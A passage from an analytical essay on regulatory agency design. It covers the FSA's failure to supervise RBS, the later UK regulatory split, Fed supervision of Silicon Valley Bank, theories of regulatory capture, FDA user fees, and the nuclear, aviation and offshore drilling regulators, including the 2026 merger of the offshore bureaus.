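Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a much larger failure. In October 2007 it led a group of banks that bought ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information about it. A year later RBS could no longer borrow enough to keep going, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA blamed the bank's managers first, but also the international capital rules and its own approach to supervision. Under the stricter rules agreed after the crisis, RBS would have had a main capital ratio of about 2% at the end of 2007. A similar bank now needs at least 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends freely.

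RBS's supervisors had mostly done what the FSA asked of them, and held 511 meetings with the bank between January 2005 and its failure. But only seven people supervised RBS at the start of 2005, and the bank would grow to 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries. In 2006 the FSA's leaders adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", and later merged the RBS team with the one for Barclays. By October 2007 the equivalent of four and a half people worked on RBS. One person covered the investment banking of both banks, and when that person left in September 2007, the FSA took until the end of April 2008 to find a replacement.

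The FSA also offered a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to firms that cooperated and seemed well run. RBS received it, and the number of issues on its list of required improvements fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. Supervisors rarely examined the quality of RBS's loans. They relied on the bank's managers and internal controls, and did not think it was their job to question its strategy.

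The best evidence that the FSA's broad mandate did harm comes from its board minutes. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the board's 61 major topics concerned the soundness of banks. The managing director responsible for the big banks reported 229 items to the board, of which five concerned bank soundness. Two of those five were about the rival bids for ABN AMRO, and they covered how national regulators would divide responsibilities, not the danger to the buyer. The board spent much of its time on the treatment of consumers. The FSA had inherited several mis-selling scandals, and its Treating Customers Fairly programme took up much of the time of the small teams that also had to judge whether banks were safe.

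Still, the board probably neglected bank soundness mainly because its members thought banks were safe and shared the common belief that new financial products had made the system more stable. In 2006 and 2007, FSA specialists also spent much of their time on a prudential task, checking the models that banks would use under Basel II, the new international capital rules. A bank as large as RBS could have more than a hundred of these models. The FSA later concluded that this work, which a purely prudential agency would also have had to do, did not make banks significantly more robust.

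The attention to conduct did not prevent misconduct either. During the same years, British banks sold millions of customers payment protection insurance they did not need or could not use, and eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. Because the agency did badly at both its tasks, it may have had a problem other than how it balanced them.

Political pressure was part of that problem. In May 2005 Brown called for "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. That month Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that the FSA was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that the team supervising HSBC, another of the world's largest banks, had only six people. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. The FSA later judged that a proposal for tougher supervision before the crisis would almost certainly have met complaints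 that it was harming London.

An agency explaining its failure has reason to blame politicians, but McCarthy wrote his letter before there was a failure to explain. Politicians also had reasons to emphasise some causes over others. Hoban, in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, gave equal weight to the FSA's design and its culture, and used the point about culture to attack the Labour opposition. By then his government had decided to break up the FSA. Parallel Parliament's *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report) Debate* (2011) includes the argument for doing so, which was that the FSA alone had been responsible for everything from the soundness of the largest banks to the conduct of about 25,000 intermediaries.

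The Dutch experience suggests that separation would not have been enough. The Netherlands had split prudential from conduct supervision before the crisis, and its central bank, the prudential supervisor, was ABN AMRO's home regulator. The Dutch state still had to nationalise the Dutch business of Fortis, one of RBS's partners in the takeover, in October 2008. The FSA also changed its approach while it still had its whole remit. It abolished the regulatory dividend, made bank soundness a priority and had 23 people on the RBS team by June 2011. The FSA's broad remit made it easier to neglect the banks, but the belief that they were safe and the demand for light-touch regulation better explain why so few people tried to correct that neglect.

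### Two authorities

Parliament abolished the FSA in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how these and tens of thousands of other firms treat their customers. A committee at the Bank watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The FSA had considered a smaller change in 2009, when its board agreed that if it remained a single authority, it should have separate sub-boards for prudential and conduct matters.

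Adair Turner, the FSA's last chairman, gave the strongest argument for the split. He reasoned that supervisors with no other job will keep working on bank soundness even when most of the world thinks the risk is low. In such periods, a broader agency sees few emergencies that would remind it of its prudential work, while customers complain about bad treatment all the time.

No British bank has since needed a rescue on the scale of RBS, but the split isn't the only reason. Banks everywhere now have to hold more capital, and British supervisors had become tougher before 2013. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in California in March 2023, HSBC bought its British business for £1 without public money. The sale was easier because, the year before, the PRA had required the bank's London branch to become a separate company with its own capital. That suggests competent prudential supervision, although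 the British company was in trouble mainly because of its parent.

The FCA's record is less encouraging. London Capital & Finance, which sold high-interest bonds to the public, collapsed in 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, investigated and found that FCA staff had read the agency's remit too narrowly. They had paid too little attention to the bonds because selling them was not a regulated activity, even though the FCA had authorised the company. They also lacked training in reading a firm's accounts for signs of fraud, so splitting the old authority had not given the conduct regulator enough financial expertise. The FCA still has a broad remit, since it is the prudential supervisor for the many firms that the PRA does not cover.

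### Growth as a secondary objective

In 2023 Parliament brought competitiveness back in a stronger form. The FSA had only needed to take it into account. The Financial Services and Markets Act gave both authorities a *secondary objective* to help the British economy, and particularly its financial sector, compete internationally and grow in the medium to long term. They must pursue this as far as reasonably possible, but only while advancing their main objectives.

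This ranking removes some priority goal ambiguity, since the PRA must reject a proposal that would help banks grow but make them unsafe. It gives less guidance in ordinary cases, where a rule adds a little safety but slows growth somewhat, because Parliament did not specify how much safety is enough. A government that wants lighter regulation can press for it in these cases without changing the ranking. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, told City leaders in November 2024 that efforts to eliminate risk after the financial crisis had gone too far. Staff also have to spend time assessing and reporting on the second goal.

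A House of Lords committee examined the new objective in *Growing pains: clarity and culture change required*, published in June 2025. Financial firms complained about slow approvals, the cost of compliance and overlapping requests for information from the two authorities. The committee criticised a culture of risk aversion at the regulators and wanted better ways to measure their progress. Much of the evidence came from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and they could describe their costs more easily than anyone could measure a bank failure that did not happen. The complaint about overlap is more useful for deciding whether to split an agency, because overlap is a drawback of splitting that Lee's framework would predict.

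Some signs suggest that the objective influences decisions. In January 2025 the PRA delayed the last part of the international capital rules until 2027, citing competitiveness and uncertainty about what the United States would do. It is too early to tell whether such decisions help the economy grow or make banks less safe, since the damage from weak supervision before 2008 took years to appear.

### The Federal Reserve's climate work

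The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates and supervises many American banks. In December 2020 it joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that share methods for dealing with climate risks. A flood can destroy the houses that secure a bank's mortgages, for example, and a new carbon tax can bankrupt some of its borrowers. In 2023 the Fed had the six largest American banks estimate how such events would affect their loans, but the results did not affect their capital requirements. That October the Fed and two other regulators published principles on climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

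Tirole opposes climate mandates for central banks but considers testing banks' resilience to climate risk already part of their remit. He objects to relaxing safety rules for green lending or buying bonds to make green investment cheaper. He argues that central banks have no democratic mandate for such policies and lack the staff to check companies' claims about emissions. The Fed's climate work was mostly of the kind he accepts, and its chair, Jerome Powell, said in January 2023 that it would not become a "climate policymaker". This work was not clearly mission creep, because supervisors were applying their existing purpose to a new hazard.

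The Fed left the network in January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office. It said the network's work had broadened into subjects outside the Fed's legal mandate.

### What supervisors found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, when the state regulator closed it.

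Some Republican politicians and conservative commentators argued that climate and social issues had distracted the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. In 2021, Senator Pat Toomey had accused it of straying from its mission by researching such subjects.

The Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure gives some evidence on this. According to its *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding is a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. The Fed also listed the findings individually, and they are grouped by subject below.

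| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| The board, internal audit and overall risk management | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Climate or social issues | 0 |

The absence of climate findings does not rule out distraction, because supervisors could have spent time on climate without issuing a finding about it. But SVB was not among the six banks in the climate exercise, and regulators published their climate principles only after it had failed. The evidence better fits a milder argument, that other newer concerns distracted supervisors. Nearly half the findings were about technology and suppliers, and the Fed itself suggested that it may have moved staff from banks like SVB to newer concerns such as cybersecurity.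 This was still prudential work, since a cyberattack can cause a bank to fail, but a cyberattack did not cause SVB's failure.

Supervisors knew about some of the dangers that sank Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). They noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes supervisors' committees discussing liquidity and moving inflation and rising rates from a "watch list" to "top risks". The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* acknowledges that supervisors still missed some of the problems that combined to sink the bank. Until 2021 they gave SVB's liquidity the highest rating, partly because a standard measure counted its large uninsured deposits as a stable source of funding.

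SVB got less attention as it grew. Its scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Across the Federal Reserve, the number of supervisors fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37%. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed had raised the asset threshold for its more demanding supervisory group from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. When SVB moved to that group in 2021, the Fed enlarged its team from about eight people to a planned 20, but the new supervisors needed time to learn about the bank.

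Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement with SVB about its technology because they expected policymakers not to support it. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's ratings and began drafting another agreement, which was unfinished when the bank failed seven months later.

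Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned the review, and he had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed his predecessor's policies. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate increases instead of the 2018 reforms. Both explanations could be true, since rising rates caused the losses and stricter rules would have left SVB better able to survive them. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that the reviewers had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth. Slow decisions and pressure for a lighter approach therefore explain the supervisory failure much better than climate work does.

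### Back to material financial risk

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, thought instead that supervisors had spent too much time on paperwork and not enough on the risks that make banks fail. In June 2025 she pointed out that about two-thirds of large banks had an unsatisfactory rating, even though most of them met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. In October she told examiners to focus on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to procedures and documentation. The Fed withdrew its climate principles that month. Bowman also planned to cut the supervision division in Washington by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026.

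Barr, who remained a governor, opposed the withdrawal of the climate principles and warned that weaker supervision and fewer staff would make it harder to act before a problem became a crisis. Bowman's supporters can reply that a smaller staff covering fewer subjects may still spend more time on each important risk.

SVB supports part of each argument. The 15 findings on technology and suppliers suggest that examiners could have used their time better. But supervisors also issued six liquidity findings 16 months before the bank failed, and these were mostly about procedures, such as how the bank designed its stress tests and planned for an emergency. An examiner told to avoid paperwork might have left them out, because SVB still seemed to have plenty of liquidity.

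In November 2025 the Fed also made it easier for a large bank to count as "well managed". A bank can now keep that status with one deficient rating out of three, unless that deficiency is of the most serious kind. In August 2022, seven months before SVB collapsed, supervisors rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory and its governance deficient, so it would have qualified under the new rule.

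## Capture: narrow remits, industry fees and promoting what one polices

The Financial Services Authority's light-touch regulation before 2008 suited the banks, and critics often call this kind of bias toward industry "capture". They have worried most about agencies that regulate a single industry, are funded by fees from the companies they regulate, or must promote an industry while policing it. Testing these concerns requires a way to distinguish capture from ordinary failure.

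### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

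The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a theory in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors, for example, which companies can't easily do for themselves. Each company gains a lot from this and will pay for lobbying and campaigns, while each customer loses too little to bother organising. In one test, he compared the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

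Stigler also recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Large companies stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the limit because it kept newcomers out. The limit might equally have lasted because the public liked it, or because changing any regulation is hard.

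Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry that aimed at this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive is not enough to prove regulatory capture. Evidence of motive has been compared to neighbours hearing a murder victim argue with his son a few days before the killing. The police should question the son, but a jury could not convict him on that evidence.

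The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes on flights between American states, comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and it granted none. In the mid-1970s, airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, charged $18.75 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67, which gives a rough idea of what passengers lost. Even so, Carpenter and Moss think proof of the airlines' own part in this remains elusive.

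Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *weak capture*, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer, so proof that an industry has influenced its regulator isn't enough to justify deregulation. Sometimes the industry wanted deregulation in the first place. They call it *corrosive capture* when companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most recent complaints are about this.

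Defining the public interest is the hardest part of the test. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress passed as a baseline, so that capture means moving policy away from what the law intended. This works well when a law is clear, but is less helpful when a law gives an agency two goals without ranking them. It also can't detect an industry's influence on the law itself, as in Stigler's example of truck weights.

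### One industry or several

The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that one of the most important choices legislators make about a new agency is whether it will regulate one industry or several. He expected a single-industry agency to be easier to capture, because it gets most of its information from the companies it regulates and its staff acquire skills that few other employers want. If the industry shrinks, the agency also has less to do. An agency that regulates several industries hears from rivals, and if it favours one, another may complain. Macey thought legislators sometimes chose a single-industry agency because it was easier to capture, and so would keep honouring their bargain with the industry after they left office.

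His argument depends on the industries wanting different things. Railroads and trucking companies compete for freight, for example, so a rule that helps one may hurt the other. But a chemical company has little reason to object if the EPA enforces its rules leniently against power stations, and it may hope for the same treatment. Regulating several industries therefore protects an agency better against favours that harm a rival than against lax enforcement that harms the public. Carpenter and Moss similarly expect companies to unite more easily behind deregulation, which can cut costs for all of them, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others.

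The Interstate Commerce Commission is a rough test of whether regulating more than one industry makes an agency more independent. Congress gave it authority over trucking in 1935, nearly fifty years after creating it to regulate railroads. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that it still relied on the railroads for political support and favoured them over their competitors. It also kept new trucking companies out of the market, which suited the established ones. Adding trucking did not make the commission much more independent, though regulating both industries from the start might have.

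A broad agency also makes so many decisions that outsiders may overlook a concession to one small industry, whereas specialist reporters, academics and campaigners can follow nearly everything a nuclear regulator does. In practice, companies deal with only one part of a broad agency. A drug company meets the FDA's drug reviewers, whose skills are as specialised as they would be in a separate drug agency. Breadth helps prevent capture only if the agency's leaders hear from other groups and are willing to overrule the specialists.

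Rachel Barkow, another law professor, looked for other defences in her 2010 article *Insulating Agencies*. Lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president cannot dismiss its leaders without good cause. Barkow argued that this protection does little against a well-organised industry when the people on the other side are scattered and poorly informed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has it, but budget cuts reduced its staff from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. Barkow paid more attention to where an agency gets its money, where its officials may work after they leave, and whether other bodies, such as state governments, can enforce the same law. She also wanted agencies to publish information that would help the public notice a neglected danger, and warned against giving a consumer protection agency a second goal that conflicts with protecting consumers.

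Some of these defences can work against each other. An agency that collects its own fees doesn't have to fear budget cuts by the industry's allies in Congress, but it may come to depend on the industry. Carrigan and Poole found little empirical evidence on whether self-funded agencies are more prone to capture.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

The FDA's fees are the best studied. In the 1980s the agency often took more than two years to review a new drug, and companies and patients complained, particularly people with AIDS. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency promised to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines. These are now about ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one, with two extra months for a completely new drug. A company currently pays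 more than $4 million to submit an application that includes clinical data. Fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, according to its recent figures.

A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and a rejection also meets the review deadline, so the fees do not reward the agency for approving a particular drug. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and FDA officials negotiate new goals with industry representatives before Congress renews it. The agency's budget would suffer badly if the talks failed, so officials have a reason to keep the industry as a whole reasonably content. Congress also at first let the FDA spend the fees only on reviews, so they strengthened the approval of new drugs but not the monitoring of drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and again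 in 2007.

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. For the deadline approvals, the odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very uncertain, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

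FDA staff replied that the researchers' data contained errors, and that the association was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues reported, using richer data, that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. A separate team led by Nicholas Downing examined 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that safety problems arose about 1.9 times as often in those approved close to a deadline. The association now looks fairly solid, though smaller than first estimated.

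This does not prove that the deadlines caused the harm. Reviewers probably take longer over drugs whose risks are hard to judge, so those drugs would tend to reach the deadline anyway. The studies are also about deadlines rather than fees. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes, or charge companies fees without setting deadlines.

Faster reviews also help patients. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated in 2008 that quicker approvals under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had cut short at most 56,000 years of life, even on extreme assumptions. Their results depend on how much of the speed they credit to the law, but make it hard to argue that the user-fee system as a whole moved policy away from the public interest. Both the industry and patients pushed for faster reviews.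 The evidence points more to hurried decisions near the deadline than to capture. Congress could address the hurried decisions by letting reviewers extend difficult cases.

In 2004, Carpenter used a mathematical model to show how a regulator could seem to favour certain companies without being captured. In the model, the regulator learns about a drug's safety over time and has to decide when it knows enough to approve it. It is cautious because it can't easily withdraw an approval without damaging its reputation, but it also faces pressure from patients' groups and the press not to delay.

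This can produce a pattern that looks like favouritism. Suppose that waiting another month would give the regulator new safety information worth 3 units of benefit to the public. If a drug is the first treatment for a disease, the delay does patients 10 units of harm, so the regulator should approve it now. If four similar drugs are already on sale, the delay does only 1 unit of harm, so the regulator should wait. The first company gets to market quickly and its later rivals wait longer, the result it might have bribed an official to arrange. Someone using Stigler's method would probably conclude that it had paid a bribe, even though the regulator considered only patients. Large companies may also get faster decisions without favouritism, because the regulator has reviewed more of their drugs and knows how far to trust their work.

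### Nuclear power and aviation

A regulator that must also promote an industry has a conflict in its mandate, so its decisions may favour companies even if they do nothing to influence it. Carrigan's programme ratings suggested that conflicting roles hurt performance on average, but the details vary considerably between agencies.

Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The commission gave the two jobs to different staff, but the same commissioners oversaw both. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and by the early 1970s it was more interested in a new type of reactor than in the safety of the reactors companies were already building. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency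 cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

In 1974 Congress split the commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict was one reason for the split. The government also wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, and many supporters of nuclear power thought people would trust a separate regulator more.

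The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a presidential commission reported that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's regulation. The NRC then became much stricter, and the nuclear industry has complained about it ever since. The accident seems to have changed the NRC's behaviour at least as much as the separation of regulation from promotion did, although a regulator that still had to promote nuclear power might have found it harder to respond.

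Promotion has partly returned to the NRC's mandate. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers. A regulator can consider benefits without promoting an industry, since one that ignored them would have to refuse every reactor. But the new instructions give more support to an official who wants to approve a reactor of doubtful safety.

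Japan provides stronger evidence that combining the roles can be dangerous. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* describes the agency itself as having both tasks. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a commission set up by parliament found that power companies had lobbied regulators to weaken or delay safety rules, and that regulators had gone along. That evidence covers all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, including the industry's actions, which investigators of other disasters have often been unable to document. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry.

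The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to promote the industry whose safety it regulated. In May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA analysts had recommended considering whether to make ValuJet requalify for its licence, but the agency had not acted. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety its highest priority. The lawmakers who settled the final text of the law wrote that they were responding to public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

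The FAA stayed close to the airlines. In 2003 it began an initiative that treated the companies it regulated as customers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that the airline had admitted were missing required inspections for cracks. The FAA also relied heavily on manufacturers' employees to check new aircraft on its behalf. In October 2018, after the industry lobbied for it, Congress passed a law that encouraged more of this delegation. Later that month a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

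Removing promotion from the law therefore did not end the pressure for leniency. The change may have had less effect because the FAA still depended on the manufacturers' expertise. Capture does not fully explain the crashes, because Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved, which they would have had less need to do if Boeing already controlled the agency. American airline travel also became much safer over the whole period, with no major fatal crash of an American airliner between February 2009 and January 2025.

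### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the best-known case of a regulator with conflicting tasks. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had leased, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency to be broken up. In the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010), he argued that each mission would be more effective on its own.

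Salazar created the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management to handle leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement to regulate drilling, and an office to collect the revenue. The reasoning seemed to be that an agency that collects revenue has a reason not to slow drilling down, because the government earns nothing from oil that stays in the ground. The MMS also had a reputation for being too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported on workers in a programme that collected the government's share in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine had accepted gifts from the industry, such as trips and event tickets, and two had had sexual relationships with industry employees.

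In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan doubts that the agency's structure caused the disaster. The workers in the scandal belonged to the revenue arm, which was based in Colorado and mostly employed accountants and other business staff. The arm that leased and regulated offshore areas worked near the Gulf and mostly employed scientists, engineers and inspectors. The two had so little to do with each other that they had trouble sharing data. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports his further argument that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety. Instead, its oversight focused on whether the agency was collecting enough money.

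The MMS had no clear financial motive for laxity either. Royalties went to the Treasury, states and tribes rather than to the agency. Companies' rents and fees funded part of its work, but these did not increase when it overlooked a safety problem. Congress also wanted drilling even at the expense of revenue. In 1995 it waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, and record lease sales followed.

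These are strong arguments against the claim that tax collectors corrupted safety inspectors, but they don't show that the offshore arm was free of industry influence. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that inspectors at an MMS office in Louisiana had also accepted gifts from companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and had found no violations. Leasing and regulation were also much more closely connected than revenue and regulation. And an agency can value revenue without keeping any of it. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress almost abolished the MMS in the 1990s, and the agency's role in raising money later helped to protect it.

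Carrigan puts more weight on politics. He counted 22 congressional hearings from 1982 to 1995 at which MMS staff testified and that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009 there was only one, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both moved to open more of the seabed to drilling. Public opinion shifted too. In 2001, Gallup found that Americans who put the environment ahead of energy production outnumbered those who did the opposite by 16 percentage points. By March 2010, energy was ahead by seven.

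If voters and their representatives wanted more drilling, an agency that encouraged it was partly doing what its overseers asked. That weakens the case for capture, though voters who favoured drilling presumably still wanted it to be safe. The industry did try to limit regulation. Since the early 1990s the MMS had worked with the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, on voluntary plans for managing safety offshore. When the agency proposed in 2009 to make parts of these plans compulsory, BP was among the companies that objected. The full requirement came only in October 2010, after the spill. BP's objection is evidence that the company wanted to limit regulation and acted to do so, but it is hard to say how much of the delay the industry caused, because politicians were also pressing for more production.

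The break-up of the MMS changed less than Salazar's announcement suggested. The revenue arm became a separate office within months because it already operated separately. Separating leasing from regulation took almost a year and a half, and officials identified 49 ways the two depended on each other. Carrigan reports that the two new bureaus continued to share a building in New Orleans and a computer system. A senior official told government auditors that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem. Carrigan thinks this limited effect may even have been useful. Public concern about drilling faded within a year, and the reorganisation had not committed the government to a design that suited only the public mood of 2010.

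### Leasing and safety together again

The Trump administration has now reversed half of the split, merging the leasing and safety bureaus but leaving revenue collection separate. The Interior Department announced the merger on April 3, 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the combined agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, on July 10.

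The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus had duplicate leaders, computer systems and support staff, and that one bureau can use its experts more flexibly. It keeps all existing safety regulations in force. The order also relies on reviews of the 2010 disaster, which it says mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the organisation of the MMS. The National Ocean Industries Association, an industry group, welcomed the merger and complained that two overlapping agencies had caused "inconsistencies and delays" (Offshore, *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*). Leading Democrats had asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed the order, because they thought the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

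Both sides rely on the national commission that investigated the spill. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency to Continue Negligent Offshore* (2017) acknowledges that the commission called a failure of industry management the "clear root cause". *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, emphasises the commission's finding that combining leasing with safety regulation created dangerous conflicts of interest. These findings are compatible, since a company can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented. NRDC is less accurate in saying that the split followed the commission's recommendation. Salazar ordered the split before President Obama set up the commission, though the leasing and safety bureaus became fully separate only after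 the commission had reported.

Carrigan's evidence suggests that both the hopes and the fears about the merger are somewhat exaggerated. If staff kept working together after 2011, merging their bureaus probably won't speed up their work much or suddenly make inspectors lenient. The change in leadership may matter more. From 2011 until the merger, a safety director who disagreed with the leasing bureau could take the dispute to the department's leaders. Under the merger, one director is responsible for both leasing and safety and can settle such disputes privately. The order gives the director nine months to set clear lines of authority for enforcement. Inspectors will be better protected if those lines let them stop unsafe work without permission from anyone in charge of leasing.

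*Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that the bureau's acting director, Matt Giacona, was to leave at the start of September for Halliburton, an oil services company. Halliburton did the cement work on the well that blew out in 2010. Moves like this make people suspect capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard a critic would also have to show that the company influenced the bureau's decisions. The bureau's director must report to the interior secretary on its safety and inspection programme by July 2027.

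## What predicts an agency's survival

Several of the agencies described so far no longer exist, including the Minerals Management Service, the Civil Aeronautics Board and Britain's Financial Services Authority. Political scientists once thought such endings were rare. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the agencies inside American cabinet departments in 1923, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973.

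His method made agencies look more durable than they were, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 was on neither list. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by working through the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies. He followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, though the paper gives 62%.

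Lewis then estimated what put an agency at risk. He used the *hazard*, which is roughly an agency's chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. A *hazard ratio* compares the hazards of two groups, so a ratio of 2 means one group is about twice as likely as the other to end in a given year, and 0.5 means about half as likely.

### Law, politics and age

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those the executive branch set up by itself. Abolishing a statutory agency takes a new law, and such agencies also win support more easily from the congressional committees that oversee and fund them.

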